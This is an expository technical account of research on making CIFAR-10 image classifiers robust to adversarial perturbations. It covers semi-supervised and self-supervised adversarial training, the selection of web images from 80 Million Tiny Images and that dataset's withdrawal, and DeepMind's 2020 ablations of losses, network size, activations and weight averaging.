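All these results assume that the unlabeled images come from the same source as the labeled ones. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction α of the unlabeled images in the Gaussian problem come from that source and the rest are pure noise, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², and the number of relevant images needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If half the images are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many images in total, including twice as many relevant ones. They also proved that this procedure needs at least that many, up to a constant factor.

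Irrelevant images can therefore do harm. A set of m images, of which r are relevant, is about as useful as r²/m relevant images alone. Adding 10,000 irrelevant images to 10,000 relevant ones makes the set only about as useful as 5,000 relevant images. The irrelevant images also get pseudo-labels, and they enter the average without contributing any signal.

This differs from the harm done by wrong labels, and it matters for images from the web because nobody has checked what they show. In DeepMind's experiments with such images, robust accuracy fell when the set grew from 200,000 to 500,000 images. Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop to more images from outside the ten classes.

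### Three ways to train on unlabeled images

A neural network has no formula for its robust error, so the group needed a training loss that works without labels. Uesato and colleagues started from a split much like the one behind TRADES:

adversarial risk ≤ classification error + share of images whose prediction an allowed change can alter

They called the last term the smoothness loss. Like the second term of TRADES, it needs no labels. It also has the most room for improvement, because most of the robust error of Mądry's model was boundary error. The right side can be larger than the left because it counts an image twice if the model gets it wrong and an attack can also flip it.

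They called their approach unsupervised adversarial training (UAT) and tried three versions. Suppose an unlabeled photograph shows a deer, and a classifier trained on the few labeled images labels it a horse.

With online targets (UAT-OT), the current network first classifies the clean photograph, and its prediction becomes the target. An attack then looks for an allowed change to the photograph that alters the prediction, and training moves the prediction on the attacked copy back toward the target. The target can change from "horse" to "deer" as the network improves. The loss is the second term of TRADES, except that it treats the clean prediction as a constant, so training can bring the two predictions together only by changing the attacked one.

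That modification was essential on unlabeled images. With neither it nor fixed pseudo-labels, the network learned to give all ten classes the same probability on every unlabeled image. That minimized the loss, but accuracy on test images stayed close to random guessing even without an attack.

Uesato and colleagues also adjusted the attack. If the random starting point raises the probability of the predicted class, following the gradient of the divergence raises it further, when an attack should lower it. They got better results by treating the network's top prediction as the true label and attacking that.

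With fixed targets (UAT-FT), an ordinary classifier trained on the labeled images assigns each unlabeled image a pseudo-label once, before adversarial training begins. A deer mislabeled as a horse keeps that label throughout training. Training then follows Mądry's method, with pseudo-labels in place of true labels. This version corresponds to the two-step procedure in the theorem. Carmon's group developed nearly the same method, but used the TRADES loss instead of Mądry's.

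UAT++ adds the two losses together, with a weight of 5 on the online-target term, and uses the same attacked image for both to save computation. The online-target term also reduced memorization of the training set. By the end of training, UAT-FT classified almost 100% of attacked training images correctly, while the versions with the online-target term stayed below 80%.

### Most of the gain without most of the labels

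Uesato and colleagues tested how much labels matter by withholding most of them during training. On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels and used 32,000 other training images without labels. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 unlabeled images, with a smaller limit on the attack (ε = 0.01). They compared UAT++ with the best method that used only the labeled images, and with the same kind of training given the true label of every image.

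| Robust accuracy | Few labels only | UAT++ | All labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The last column divides the gain from unlabeled images by the gain from the same images with labels. The gains are 21.6 and 23.0 points on CIFAR-10, and 18.4 and 20.2 points on SVHN. The paper gives higher percentages, "over 95%" in its abstract and 97.6% and 97.9% in its results. These seem to be ratios of accuracies rather than gains, since 54.1/55.5 is 97.5% and 84.4/86.2 is 97.9%. By that measure, a model trained without any unlabeled images would be credited with 59% of the improvement on CIFAR-10. The correct shares are a little lower than the paper's but support the same conclusion.

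UAT-OT alone gained 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN over training without unlabeled images. It also beat virtual adversarial training, an older method with a similar loss, by 6.4 and 1.6 points. The older method uses one gradient step to find the worst change, whereas UAT-OT uses ten. With many unlabeled images, UAT-FT did clearly better than UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on SVHN, and UAT++ did better than either.

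A few short runs with ℓ2 attacks gave more scattered results. At a radius of 0.87, UAT scored 55.2%, slightly above the 53.9% of the model trained with all the labels. At half that radius, UAT scored 66.3%. The model with all the labels scored 70.3%, and the one without the unlabeled images scored 47.3%, so UAT closed about 83% of the gap between them.

All the ℓ∞ scores in this comparison come from the weak 20-step FGSM test, so the absolute numbers are probably too high. The comparison between UAT++ and training with all the labels is more reliable, since any masking from the training attack should affect both. Carmon and colleagues provide independent support from SVHN. They measured 75.3% robust accuracy without the dataset's 531,000 extra images, 86.0% when those images were added with pseudo-labels, and 86.4% when they were added with their true labels.

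### How wrong can the pseudo-labels be?

UAT-FT trains on the labels its first classifier predicts, including the wrong ones. To measure the harm from these errors, Uesato and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set. They used up to 20,000 images to train first classifiers of varying quality, and another 20,000 for adversarial training, of which 4,000 kept their true labels. The pseudo-label error rate ranged from 7% when the first classifier was trained on 20,000 images to 48% when it was trained on 500. In a second series of experiments, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones.

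Robust accuracy hardly changed as the first classifier's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, UAT-FT beat the best method without unlabeled images by 6.3 points. Random label errors reduced accuracy less. It was roughly flat up to 20% wrong labels, and at 50% it had fallen by less than 10 points and was still 8.0 points above that method.

When half the labels are wrong at random in a problem with ten classes, the errors can average out over many images, because each image's true class is still by far its most likely label, at 50% compared with under 6% for each of the others. With only two classes, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

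Pseudo-labels come from a classifier, whose mistakes are systematic and don't average out. When Uesato and colleagues trained non-robust networks on the same faulty pseudo-labels, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each point of label error. Robust accuracy fell much more slowly, which they attributed to the smoothness loss. A mislabeled image does little to help the network distinguish deer from horses, but training on it still helps keep the network's predictions stable when the image changes slightly.

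That explanation may be incomplete, because another effect could contribute to the same result. These networks fail on nearly half of attacked test images even when trained with correct labels. If the images that the first classifier mislabels are mostly hard ones on which a robust network would fail anyway, mislabeling them lowers robust accuracy only slightly. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

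### Too few labels for pseudo-labeling

Pseudo-labeling eventually fails as labels become scarcer. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, UAT's accuracy fell from 54.1% with 4,000 labels to 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* that accuracy collapses with even fewer labels. They thought this cast doubt on the earlier theorem, in which one label is enough. But the theorem assumes that the first classifier is almost always right, and a network trained on 500 photographs is wrong about half the time. The collapse shows that CIFAR-10 violates that assumption.

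Their alternative needs no first classifier. It builds on Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), a self-supervised method in which a network learns useful features from images alone. BYOL makes two randomly cropped and recolored copies of a photograph and passes them through two networks, called the online and target networks. The online network learns to predict, from one copy, the target network's output for the other. The target network's parameters are a slowly moving average of the online network's past parameters. To predict well, the online network has to capture what the copies share, such as the deer, and ignore the crop and the colors.

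The robust version, BYORL, puts an attack in between. One training step runs as follows:

1. Make two copies of the photograph, and pass one through the target network unchanged.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD on the other copy, looking for the allowed change that makes the online network's prediction least similar to the target's output.
3. Update the online network to make its prediction on the attacked copy more similar to that output.
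4. Swap the copies and repeat.

Gowal and colleagues used labels only after this training, when they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features. They had also considered training the online network to produce matching outputs for clean and attacked copies of an image, but this made it more likely to collapse into giving the same output for every image, as UAT-OT did without its modification.

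With 500 labels, BYORL reached 65.43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255. The best earlier model trained on CIFAR-10 alone had reached 69.24% with all 50,000 labels. Adding 500,000 unlabeled web images raised BYORL to 75.50%, above the previous record of 72.91%, still with 500 labels. With all the labels it reached 77.61%. These scores come from a version of AA+MT with Square Attack added, so they are more trustworthy than the 2019 ones.

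Across the experiments, BYORL with 500 labels did at least as well as UAT-FT with 5,000 to 10,000. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged pseudo-labeling, because UAT-FT's first classifier was trained only on the few labeled images. A first classifier built on ordinary BYOL features would presumably have made far fewer mistakes, but Gowal and colleagues did not report that combination. BYORL also takes a lot of computation, with 80 attack gradients per image in each of 1,000 passes through the data.

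The robustness came from the features, not the linear classifier on top. Training that classifier without attacks lowered robust accuracy only from 77.61% to 77.09%. An adversarially trained linear classifier on ordinary BYOL features had 91.23% clean accuracy but only 0.05% robust accuracy.

Some of the robustness carried over to other datasets. Using features learned on CIFAR-10, BYORL scored 28.24% on CIFAR-100 under the same ℓ2 attack. That was about twice UAT-FT's 14.43%, but well below the scores of models trained directly on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, BYORL beat UAT-FT by 57.88% to 53.23% when all the labels were available, but trailed it by about four points with 1% of them.

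Against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as UAT-FT when few labels were available, but a few percentage points less accurate when labels were plentiful. Every CIFAR-10 training image has a label, so pseudo-labeling with UAT-FT remained the stronger choice for the benchmark's usual ℓ∞ test.

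## Adding unlabeled images from the web

Hiding labels in CIFAR-10 showed that adversarial training can work without most of them. But it added no new images, so it was unlikely to beat training on the fully labeled dataset. To do better, both the DeepMind group and Carmon's group took images from 80 Million Tiny Images (80M-TI). Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman compiled this dataset in 2006 by entering 75,062 nouns into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The nouns came from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them.

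The dataset holds 79,302,017 images, and CIFAR-10 is a small subset of them. To build CIFAR-10, people picked out images from ten classes and rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one object. Nobody had filtered the rest this way, and most of them show nothing from the ten classes.

### Selecting half a million images

Uesato and colleagues narrowed the dataset down automatically:

1. Query words. They kept images whose search word was a class name or a more specific term for it in WordNet, as "beagle" is for "dog".
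2. Near-copies of test images. They described each image by its GIST features, a short list of numbers that captures its overall layout, and removed every image whose features were too close to those of a CIFAR-10 test image. This removed about a million images from the full dataset. After both steps about two million remained, half of them for "dog" and only about 50,000 for "deer" or "frog".
3. Ranking. An ordinary classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% accurate on its test images, gave each image a probability of belonging to the class that its search word implied. They dropped images with a probability of 0.5 or less.
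4. Top images per class. They took the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 highest-ranked images in each class, which gave sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000. Some classes ran out before 50,000, so they repeated images at random to keep the classes equal.

The second step affects the results. In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies, and robust accuracy was roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher across all the experiments than in the corrected version. The corrected WRN-34 model with 200,000 web images beat TRADES by only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted, so a leak like the earlier one could have accounted for the whole lead.

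Carmon and colleagues selected images with a classifier rather than by search words, which they had found to be a poor guide to what an image shows. They trained the classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for everything else, represented by a million random images from 80M-TI. It told CIFAR-10 images from other tiny images 93.8% of the time. For each CIFAR-10 class, they then took the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it with the most confidence.

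Carmon and colleagues were very cautious in screening out near-copies of test images. They compared raw pixels and removed any image whose root-mean-square difference from at least one test image was less than about 36 on the 255-step brightness scale. This excluded about 13.5 million images, most of them presumably plain pictures that happened to have similar colors, and left 65.8 million candidates. The final 500,000 still contained mistakes, including many "frogs" and "deer" that were something else. They guessed that 90% to 95% of the set was relevant, and chose not to tune the selection further, partly because some irrelevant images made the experiment more realistic.

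### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues called their method robust self-training. Like UAT-FT, it gives every web image a fixed pseudo-label before adversarial training begins. The robust network then trains on both sets of images:

total loss = Σ L(x, y) over labeled images + w · Σ L(x, ỹ) over web images

Here ỹ is the pseudo-label, w is the weight of a web image relative to a labeled one, and L is the TRADES loss with β = 6. They filled half of each training batch with CIFAR-10 images and half with web images. Because there were ten times as many web images, this gave an effective w of 0.1.

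The main difference from UAT-FT is the loss. UAT-FT uses Mądry's loss, which applies the pseudo-label to the attacked copy of an image, whereas TRADES applies it only to the clean one. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same network on Carmon's images with both losses. Robust accuracy was 59.45% with TRADES, about one percentage point higher than the 58.41% with Mądry's loss.

Carmon's model, a WRN-28-10, reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it. The best comparable network that Carmon and colleagues trained without web images scored 54.1% under the same attack, so most of the improvement came from the images rather than better training settings. AutoAttack later lowered the model's robust accuracy to 59.53%, which was still the record when the DeepMind group published its 2020 study.

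Adding the same 500,000 images to ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and the resulting classifier failed on every attacked image. This roughly matches the Gaussian problem, where a classifier needs far more images to be robust than to be accurate on clean images.

Carmon and colleagues also measured the gain with randomized smoothing, a method whose guarantees hold however strong the attack. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes its answer. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error. With web images, the share of test images guaranteed correct against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. That limit is a quarter of the usual 8/255.

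DeepMind's 2019 WRN-106, trained with UAT++ on 200,000 web images, was 1.1 points more accurate than Carmon's much shallower network under a weak 20-step PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 56.03%, 3.5 points below that of Carmon's network. Gradient masking in DeepMind's model may explain part of the gap, but the two groups also used different images and training settings.

### How many images help

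The DeepMind group varied the number of web images in both studies, and the best number was different in each. The 2019 models in the table are WRN-34 networks trained with UAT++ and tested with MultiTargeted. The 2020 models are WRN-28-10 networks trained with Mądry's loss on pseudo-labels and tested with AA+MT.

| Web images | Clean, 2019 | Robust, 2019 | Clean, 2020 | Robust, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
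| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% | not tested | not tested |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1 million | not tested | not tested | 91.00% | 58.89% |

In 2019, increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. In 2020, the same increase raised it by 1.8 points. Accuracy then fell by 0.23 points at 1 million images, but that drop is no larger than the variation between identical training runs, so the 2020 results show a plateau rather than a clear peak.

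The selection of images probably explains part of the difference in results. In both studies, larger sets were worse because each added image ranked lower than those before it. But in 2019, the query words had left so few deer and frogs that the largest set had to include every image that passed the 0.5 threshold, some more than once. For the 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon's procedure with a new classifier. They could select from the whole dataset regardless of query word, so they ran short of good images only at a much larger set size.

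Uesato and colleagues blamed the 2019 drop on images from outside the ten classes, but an experiment by Carmon and colleagues casts doubt on this as the full explanation. They replaced varying shares of their 500,000 images with random ones from 80M-TI and trained a smaller network on each mixture. With 80% relevant images, robust accuracy was about as high as with the original set, and 50% still gave a noticeable gain. Even a completely random set did no harm in adversarial training, though it gave almost no benefit.

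The 2019 network may also have been too small or trained too briefly for the larger set. Its clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the set grew from 200,000 to 500,000 images, while the 2020 networks stayed close to 91% throughout. Uesato and colleagues noticed that with so many images, robust accuracy was low even on the training set, so they tried deeper networks. With 200,000 images, robust accuracy rose from 53.35% to 55.04% at 70 layers and 56.30% at 106. They didn't report results for a deeper network trained on 500,000 images, so it isn't clear whether depth could fix the problem.

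Changing the number of top-ranked images also changes their average quality. To test quantity alone, Carmon and colleagues drew random subsets of their 500,000 images, which kept the quality about the same. With 100,000 images they got about half of the gain from the full set, which suggests diminishing returns. But with 40,000, the model did worse than one trained without web images. They suspected that their training settings didn't suit such a small set, and warned against extrapolating from the results.

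How the images are selected can matter as much as how many there are. The new set in the 2020 study was selected by the same procedure as Carmon's, with only the classifier changed. Both sets had 500,000 images, but the new one gave 0.71 points more, and 0.81 points more with the study's largest model.

### Mixing labeled and web images

The plateau in 2020 may also have come from how often the network trained on each image. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10, so with 500,000 web images the network trained on each CIFAR-10 image ten times as often as each web image. With 1 million web images the ratio was twenty to one, so the added images had little influence.

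Gowal and colleagues varied the proportions using Carmon's 500,000 images:

| Labeled to web images in each batch | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10:0 | 50.80% |
| 9:1 | 51.79% |
| 7:3 | 56.58% |
| 5:5 | 58.41% |
| 3:7 | 59.36% |
| 1:9 | 58.06% |

The best ratio of labeled to unlabeled images, 3:7, raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points over equal shares. Robust accuracy was lower at 1:9, where the network sees all the images almost equally often, so it still helped to favor the images that people had checked. In 2019, Uesato and colleagues had given the two groups equal total weight because they feared that images unlike those in CIFAR-10 would hurt training. The later result suggests they were a little too cautious, at least for Carmon's selection.

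With 1 million images, the 3:7 ratio gained 1.32 points over equal shares. That brings the 58.89% in the earlier table to about 60.2%, higher than any 500,000-image result for this network and loss. But Gowal and colleagues didn't report the 3:7 ratio for their own set of 500,000. If it gained the same 0.95 points there, the two sets would be almost level at about 60%, and the second half million images would have added very little but done no harm.

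### How unlabeled was the data?

Nobody labeled the additional images by hand, but choosing them relied heavily on labels. Both groups selected images with a classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and kept equal numbers per class, a balance that raw web data doesn't have. The DeepMind group also used the search words, which are a weak kind of label. Carmon found that half a million random images from the same dataset were almost useless, which shows how much depended on this selection.

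The dataset was also unusually suitable because CIFAR-10's images came from the same searches and were shrunk in the same way, so the selected images resembled the benchmark more closely than images from another source would have. Most applications don't have a larger unlabeled pool from which their labeled data came.

To test the effect of a mismatch between labeled and unlabeled images, Uesato and colleagues repeated their experiment with 4,000 labels but drew the 32,000 unlabeled images from the 200,000 selected web images. UAT++ reached 48.6% robust accuracy, compared with 54.1% when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 and 32.5% without any unlabeled images. The gain from the web images was therefore about three quarters of the gain from the CIFAR-10 images.

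That test was less demanding than it looks, because the classifier used to select the web images had been trained with all the labels, including the ones the experiment was supposed to withhold. Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test and acknowledged the same flaw. With 8,000 labels for the pseudo-labeling step, they matched the best fully supervised model, and with 2,000 they came within about two points of it. They thought that training the selector on fewer labels would change little, because moderate numbers of irrelevant images had done little harm. This seems plausible for 8,000 labels, but neither group tested it.

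The experiments therefore support adding images without new labels only when there are already enough labels to train a good classifier and a large pool contains enough relevant images.

### The withdrawal of 80M-TI

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took 80 Million Tiny Images offline at the end of June 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported in *Large image datasets* that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a single racial slur, and the dataset also included pornographic pictures taken without consent. Prabhu and Birhane objected more broadly to collecting pictures of people without asking them. By the creators' count, 23% of the images, or about 18 million, had people in them.

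The slurs came from WordNet, whose nouns the creators had used as search terms without screening them. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they apologized and explained why they wouldn't try to clean the dataset. Its 79 million images were too many to check by hand, and people often can't recognize what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows, so even a full inspection might miss offensive ones. *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases* quotes them as adding that such material alienates people whom the field is trying to include. Torralba also said that the labels should have been screened by hand, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*. That would have been far easier than checking the images, since there were only 75,062 labels.

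The creators said the dataset would not return and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. The subsets chosen for adversarial training contained mostly animals and vehicles, so they probably left out most of the offensive material, but the request covered them too. Both groups had already published their selected images, and DeepMind's October 2020 study still used images from 80M-TI for its best results. In 2021 the DeepMind group turned to generated images, which required no photographs beyond the CIFAR-10 training set.

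## Losses, model size, activations and weight averaging

The DeepMind group's improvement came only partly from more images. Robust accuracy also depends on the loss, the network and many smaller training settings. Published methods differed in so many of these that it was hard to tell which mattered. In their October 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 models to find out.

### One change at a time

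The baseline was a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters, trained with Mądry's method and ten PGD steps. Most experiments changed only one setting. The group ran them once with CIFAR-10 only and once with Carmon's 500,000 web images added.

For each setting they trained two networks with early stopping, keeping the version of each network that did best on the held-out images during training. Early stopping guards against robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They then chose the network that did better on the same held-out images and evaluated it with AA+MT on the full test set.

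They trained the baseline ten times. Its robust accuracy was 50.80% ± 0.23 without web images and 58.41% ± 0.25 with them. If these margins are standard deviations, a single run can land half a point from the average by luck, so a gain of 0.3 points could be chance, while a gain of one point is probably real. Taking the better of two runs also favors each change over the baseline average, but by no more than about 0.13 points on average.

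### Changing the loss

Replacing Mądry's loss with TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.11 points without web images and by about the same amount with them. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points without web images and by 2.6 points with them.

This contradicted Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who had reported earlier in 2020 that Mądry's method with early stopping did as well as the newer losses. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) offered a likely explanation in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. The original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice's group used 0.0005. (Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, which discourages overfitting.) On a WRN-34-10, Pang's group measured 52.19% for Mądry's method with the larger value. TRADES scored slightly lower with the smaller value, at 51.54%, but higher with the larger one, at 53.80%.

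The attack used in training can also maximize a different loss from the one the network minimizes. When Gowal and colleagues changed the attack in TRADES to maximize cross-entropy instead of the usual divergence, robust accuracy rose by 0.85 points without web images but fell by 0.47 with them. Changing the attack in Mądry's method to maximize the divergence lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points without web images and 1.5 with them. The margin loss caused the gradient masking described earlier.

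Models can also be trained against larger perturbations than the test allows. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 improved Mądry's method by 1.01 points without web images, almost as much as switching to TRADES, but by only 0.36 points with them. The larger radius and TRADES both seem to trade some clean accuracy for robustness, which may explain why combining them doesn't reliably help. With TRADES, raising the radius to 8.8/255 gained 0.89 points without web images but lost 0.24 with them.

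### Local linearization

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), changed the objective more radically, mainly to save computation. Its starting point was that adversarial training fails when the training attack takes too few steps. WRN-28-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps had 0% accuracy under MultiTargeted, compared with 45.9% for four steps and 46.1% for sixteen. The failures came from gradient masking, in the form of a very jagged loss surface.

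They therefore penalized the jaggedness directly. The gradient at an image x gives a straight-line forecast of the loss at any nearby image x + δ. The largest error in that forecast, over all allowed changes, measures how far the loss is from linear:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

Suppose the loss on a clean image is 0.2 and, based on the gradient, we expect a certain change to the image to increase it by 0.3, to 0.5. If the actual loss after the change is 1.1, the error is 0.6. In Qin's experiments, γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 after training with four or more.

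A small γ doesn't make a network robust if the loss rises steeply in a straight line. But Qin and colleagues proved that an attack can change the loss by at most the forecast change plus γ:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Their training loss penalizes both terms on the right. Each step searches for the change δ* at which the forecast is most wrong, then minimizes

ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ* · ∇ℓ(x)|

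where λ and μ are weights chosen by the researchers. The search is still an attack of a kind, but a short one is enough because the penalty keeps the surface smooth.

The savings were largest on ImageNet. With changes of up to 4/255, a network trained with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for ordinary adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 chips. These scores come from only 1,000 images, but a gap of seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. They also exclude the MultiTargeted attack, which would have been too slow with 1,000 classes. At 16/255, every method tested scored below 8%. Qin and colleagues noticed that attacked images at this limit visibly contained parts of other objects, and doubted that the limit was sensible.

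On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the regularizer scored 52.81% under MultiTargeted, barely above the 52.58% of the published TRADES model. Later results also weaken the case for using the regularizer on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues left such regularizers out of their 2020 study, where ordinary adversarial training with two attack steps reached 47.75% under AA+MT and didn't collapse, perhaps because of early stopping or a different step size.

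### Depth against width

Adding layers to a Wide ResNet makes it deeper and increases the number of parameters roughly in proportion. Widening it gives every layer more channels, the separate feature maps that a layer computes. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because each layer connects all its input channels to all its output channels.

| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With web images |
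|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-20 | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| WRN-46-10 | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

The fairest comparison of depth and width is between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which both take around five hours to train and, by a rough calculation, have about 145 million parameters each. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust without web images and 0.66 points more robust with them. Clean accuracy also tended to rise with size, so using a larger network avoids the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that comes with TRADES or a larger attack radius.

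Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, training more than 1,200 networks and repeating each experiment with different random seeds. They confirmed that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones for the same amount of computation, but robustness dropped quickly once the ratio of total depth to total width, counted in blocks of layers and width multipliers, passed about 7:3. Networks also did better when fewer of the extra layers were in the last third.

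Increasing model size alone improved robustness only slightly. With plain TRADES and no web images, a WRN-28-10 scored 51.66% under AutoAttack, and a WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, scored 52.80%.

### Activation functions

After each layer, a network passes its values through an activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change to an image can abruptly change the gradient that both the attack and the training rely on. SiLU, also called Swish, is a smooth alternative:

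SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, its slope changes only from 0.495 to 0.505.

Cihang Xie and colleagues argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that a smoother gradient helps the training attack find harder examples and improves the parameter updates. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised robust accuracy from 33% to 38.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

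On CIFAR-10 the effect was smaller and less consistent. SiLU gained 0.60 points without web images and 1.13 with them. GELU, which is also smooth and has nearly the same shape, gained 0.96 points with web images but nothing without them. Softplus, also smooth, lost points in both settings (0.19 and 0.58). Smoothness alone therefore can't explain the results. Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

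Later results suggest that the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the rest of the training procedure. Huang and colleagues found that these functions mostly did no better than ReLU in a basic 100-epoch procedure (an epoch is one pass through the training images). SiLU did help in a 400-epoch procedure modeled on DeepMind's, with weight averaging. Pang and colleagues found a clear gain from softplus on a small network but a smaller gain on larger ones.

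### Weight averaging

The parameters of a network keep moving during training, partly because each update uses only a small batch of images. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ′, that follows the first more slowly. After every training step it applies

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Here θ denotes the current parameters, and τ, the decay rate, is slightly below 1. With τ = 0.995, the newest parameters make up 0.5% of the average, and those from 200 steps earlier make up about 0.18%. Training continues from θ, and θ′ is used only for testing during training and for classifying images afterward. The method needs memory for the second copy but no additional attacks or gradients.

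Gowal and colleagues reported gains of 1.41 points without web images and 0.73 points with them. The gain without web images was larger than the gain from TRADES and came with no noticeable drop in clean accuracy.

There are two common explanations for why weight averaging helps. It tends to find flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters matter less and solutions often generalize better. It also approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, while running only one network. The 2020 study suggests a more practical benefit, which is that early stopping is less likely to miss the best robust accuracy. Without averaging, robust accuracy peaked only briefly after the second cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, whereas with averaging it stayed high for about 25 epochs. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021)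 notes that averaging did not fully prevent robust overfitting.

Without web images, every value of τ from 0.995 to 0.999 gained at least 1.3 points. With web images, 0.995 was best, and 0.999 made the network 1.25 points worse than no averaging. The run with web images had only a quarter as many steps, so a slow average may have included too many outdated parameters. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) warns that the benefit may depend strongly on the decay rate and on when averaging starts.

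Other researchers were studying the effect of weight averaging on robustness at the same time as Gowal and colleagues, who believed that nobody had done so. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* appeared in September 2020, and Tianlong Chen and colleagues posted similar results at the end of that month. The agreement between these studies makes the finding more credible than a single study would.

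### Changes that did not help

Several standard techniques from ordinary image classification had no benefit or did harm:

- Longer training. Doubling the number of epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points without web images and 1.43 with them, even with early stopping.
- Smoother learning-rate schedules. The baseline cuts the learning rate tenfold at two points. Lowering it gradually along a cosine curve cost 3.3 points without web images and 0.5 with them.
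- Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in each label. Gowal and colleagues hoped that it would soften the effect of wrong pseudo-labels, but all five strengths they tried lowered robust accuracy slightly. On the human-labeled images it made little difference.
- Automatic augmentation, which distorts training images in many ways to add variety. RandAugment lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points without web images and 5.9 with them. AutoAugment and AugMix did less damage.

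The final recipe also omitted some changes that produced small gains. Randomly turning training images gray added 0.69 points in one setting and 0.29 in the other. Using sixteen attack steps instead of ten added about half a point in both settings but required 60% more computation on attacks.

### The combined models

Gowal and colleagues then trained a WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, using TRADES, SiLU and weight averaging. The table shows the gain from each change on its own. For the larger network, it uses the WRN-46-20 result, because they didn't test a WRN-70-16 with all the other settings at baseline.

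| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With web images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | +0.88 | not used |
| 3:7 mix of labeled and web images | – | +0.95 |
| New selection of 500,000 web images | – | +0.71 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Baseline plus all these gains | 57.24% | 65.70% |
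| Combined WRN-70-16 under AA+MT | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| Combined WRN-70-16 under AutoAttack | 57.20% | 65.88% |

The previous records under AutoAttack were 53.74% without additional images and 59.53% with them. Even without web images, the combined model beat the group's 2019 model, which had reached 56.03% with 200,000 of them.

The gains add up almost exactly, partly by luck, because the final network is larger than WRN-46-20. But the pattern also holds for models of the same size. With web images, the combined recipe on a WRN-28-10 scored 62.76% under AA+MT (62.80% under AutoAttack), while adding the separate gains, excluding the one from size, gives 62.97%. Without web images, a WRN-34-20 rose from 52.91% to 56.82%, compared with a predicted 56.91%. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gains from the tricks they tested didn't fully add up when combined.

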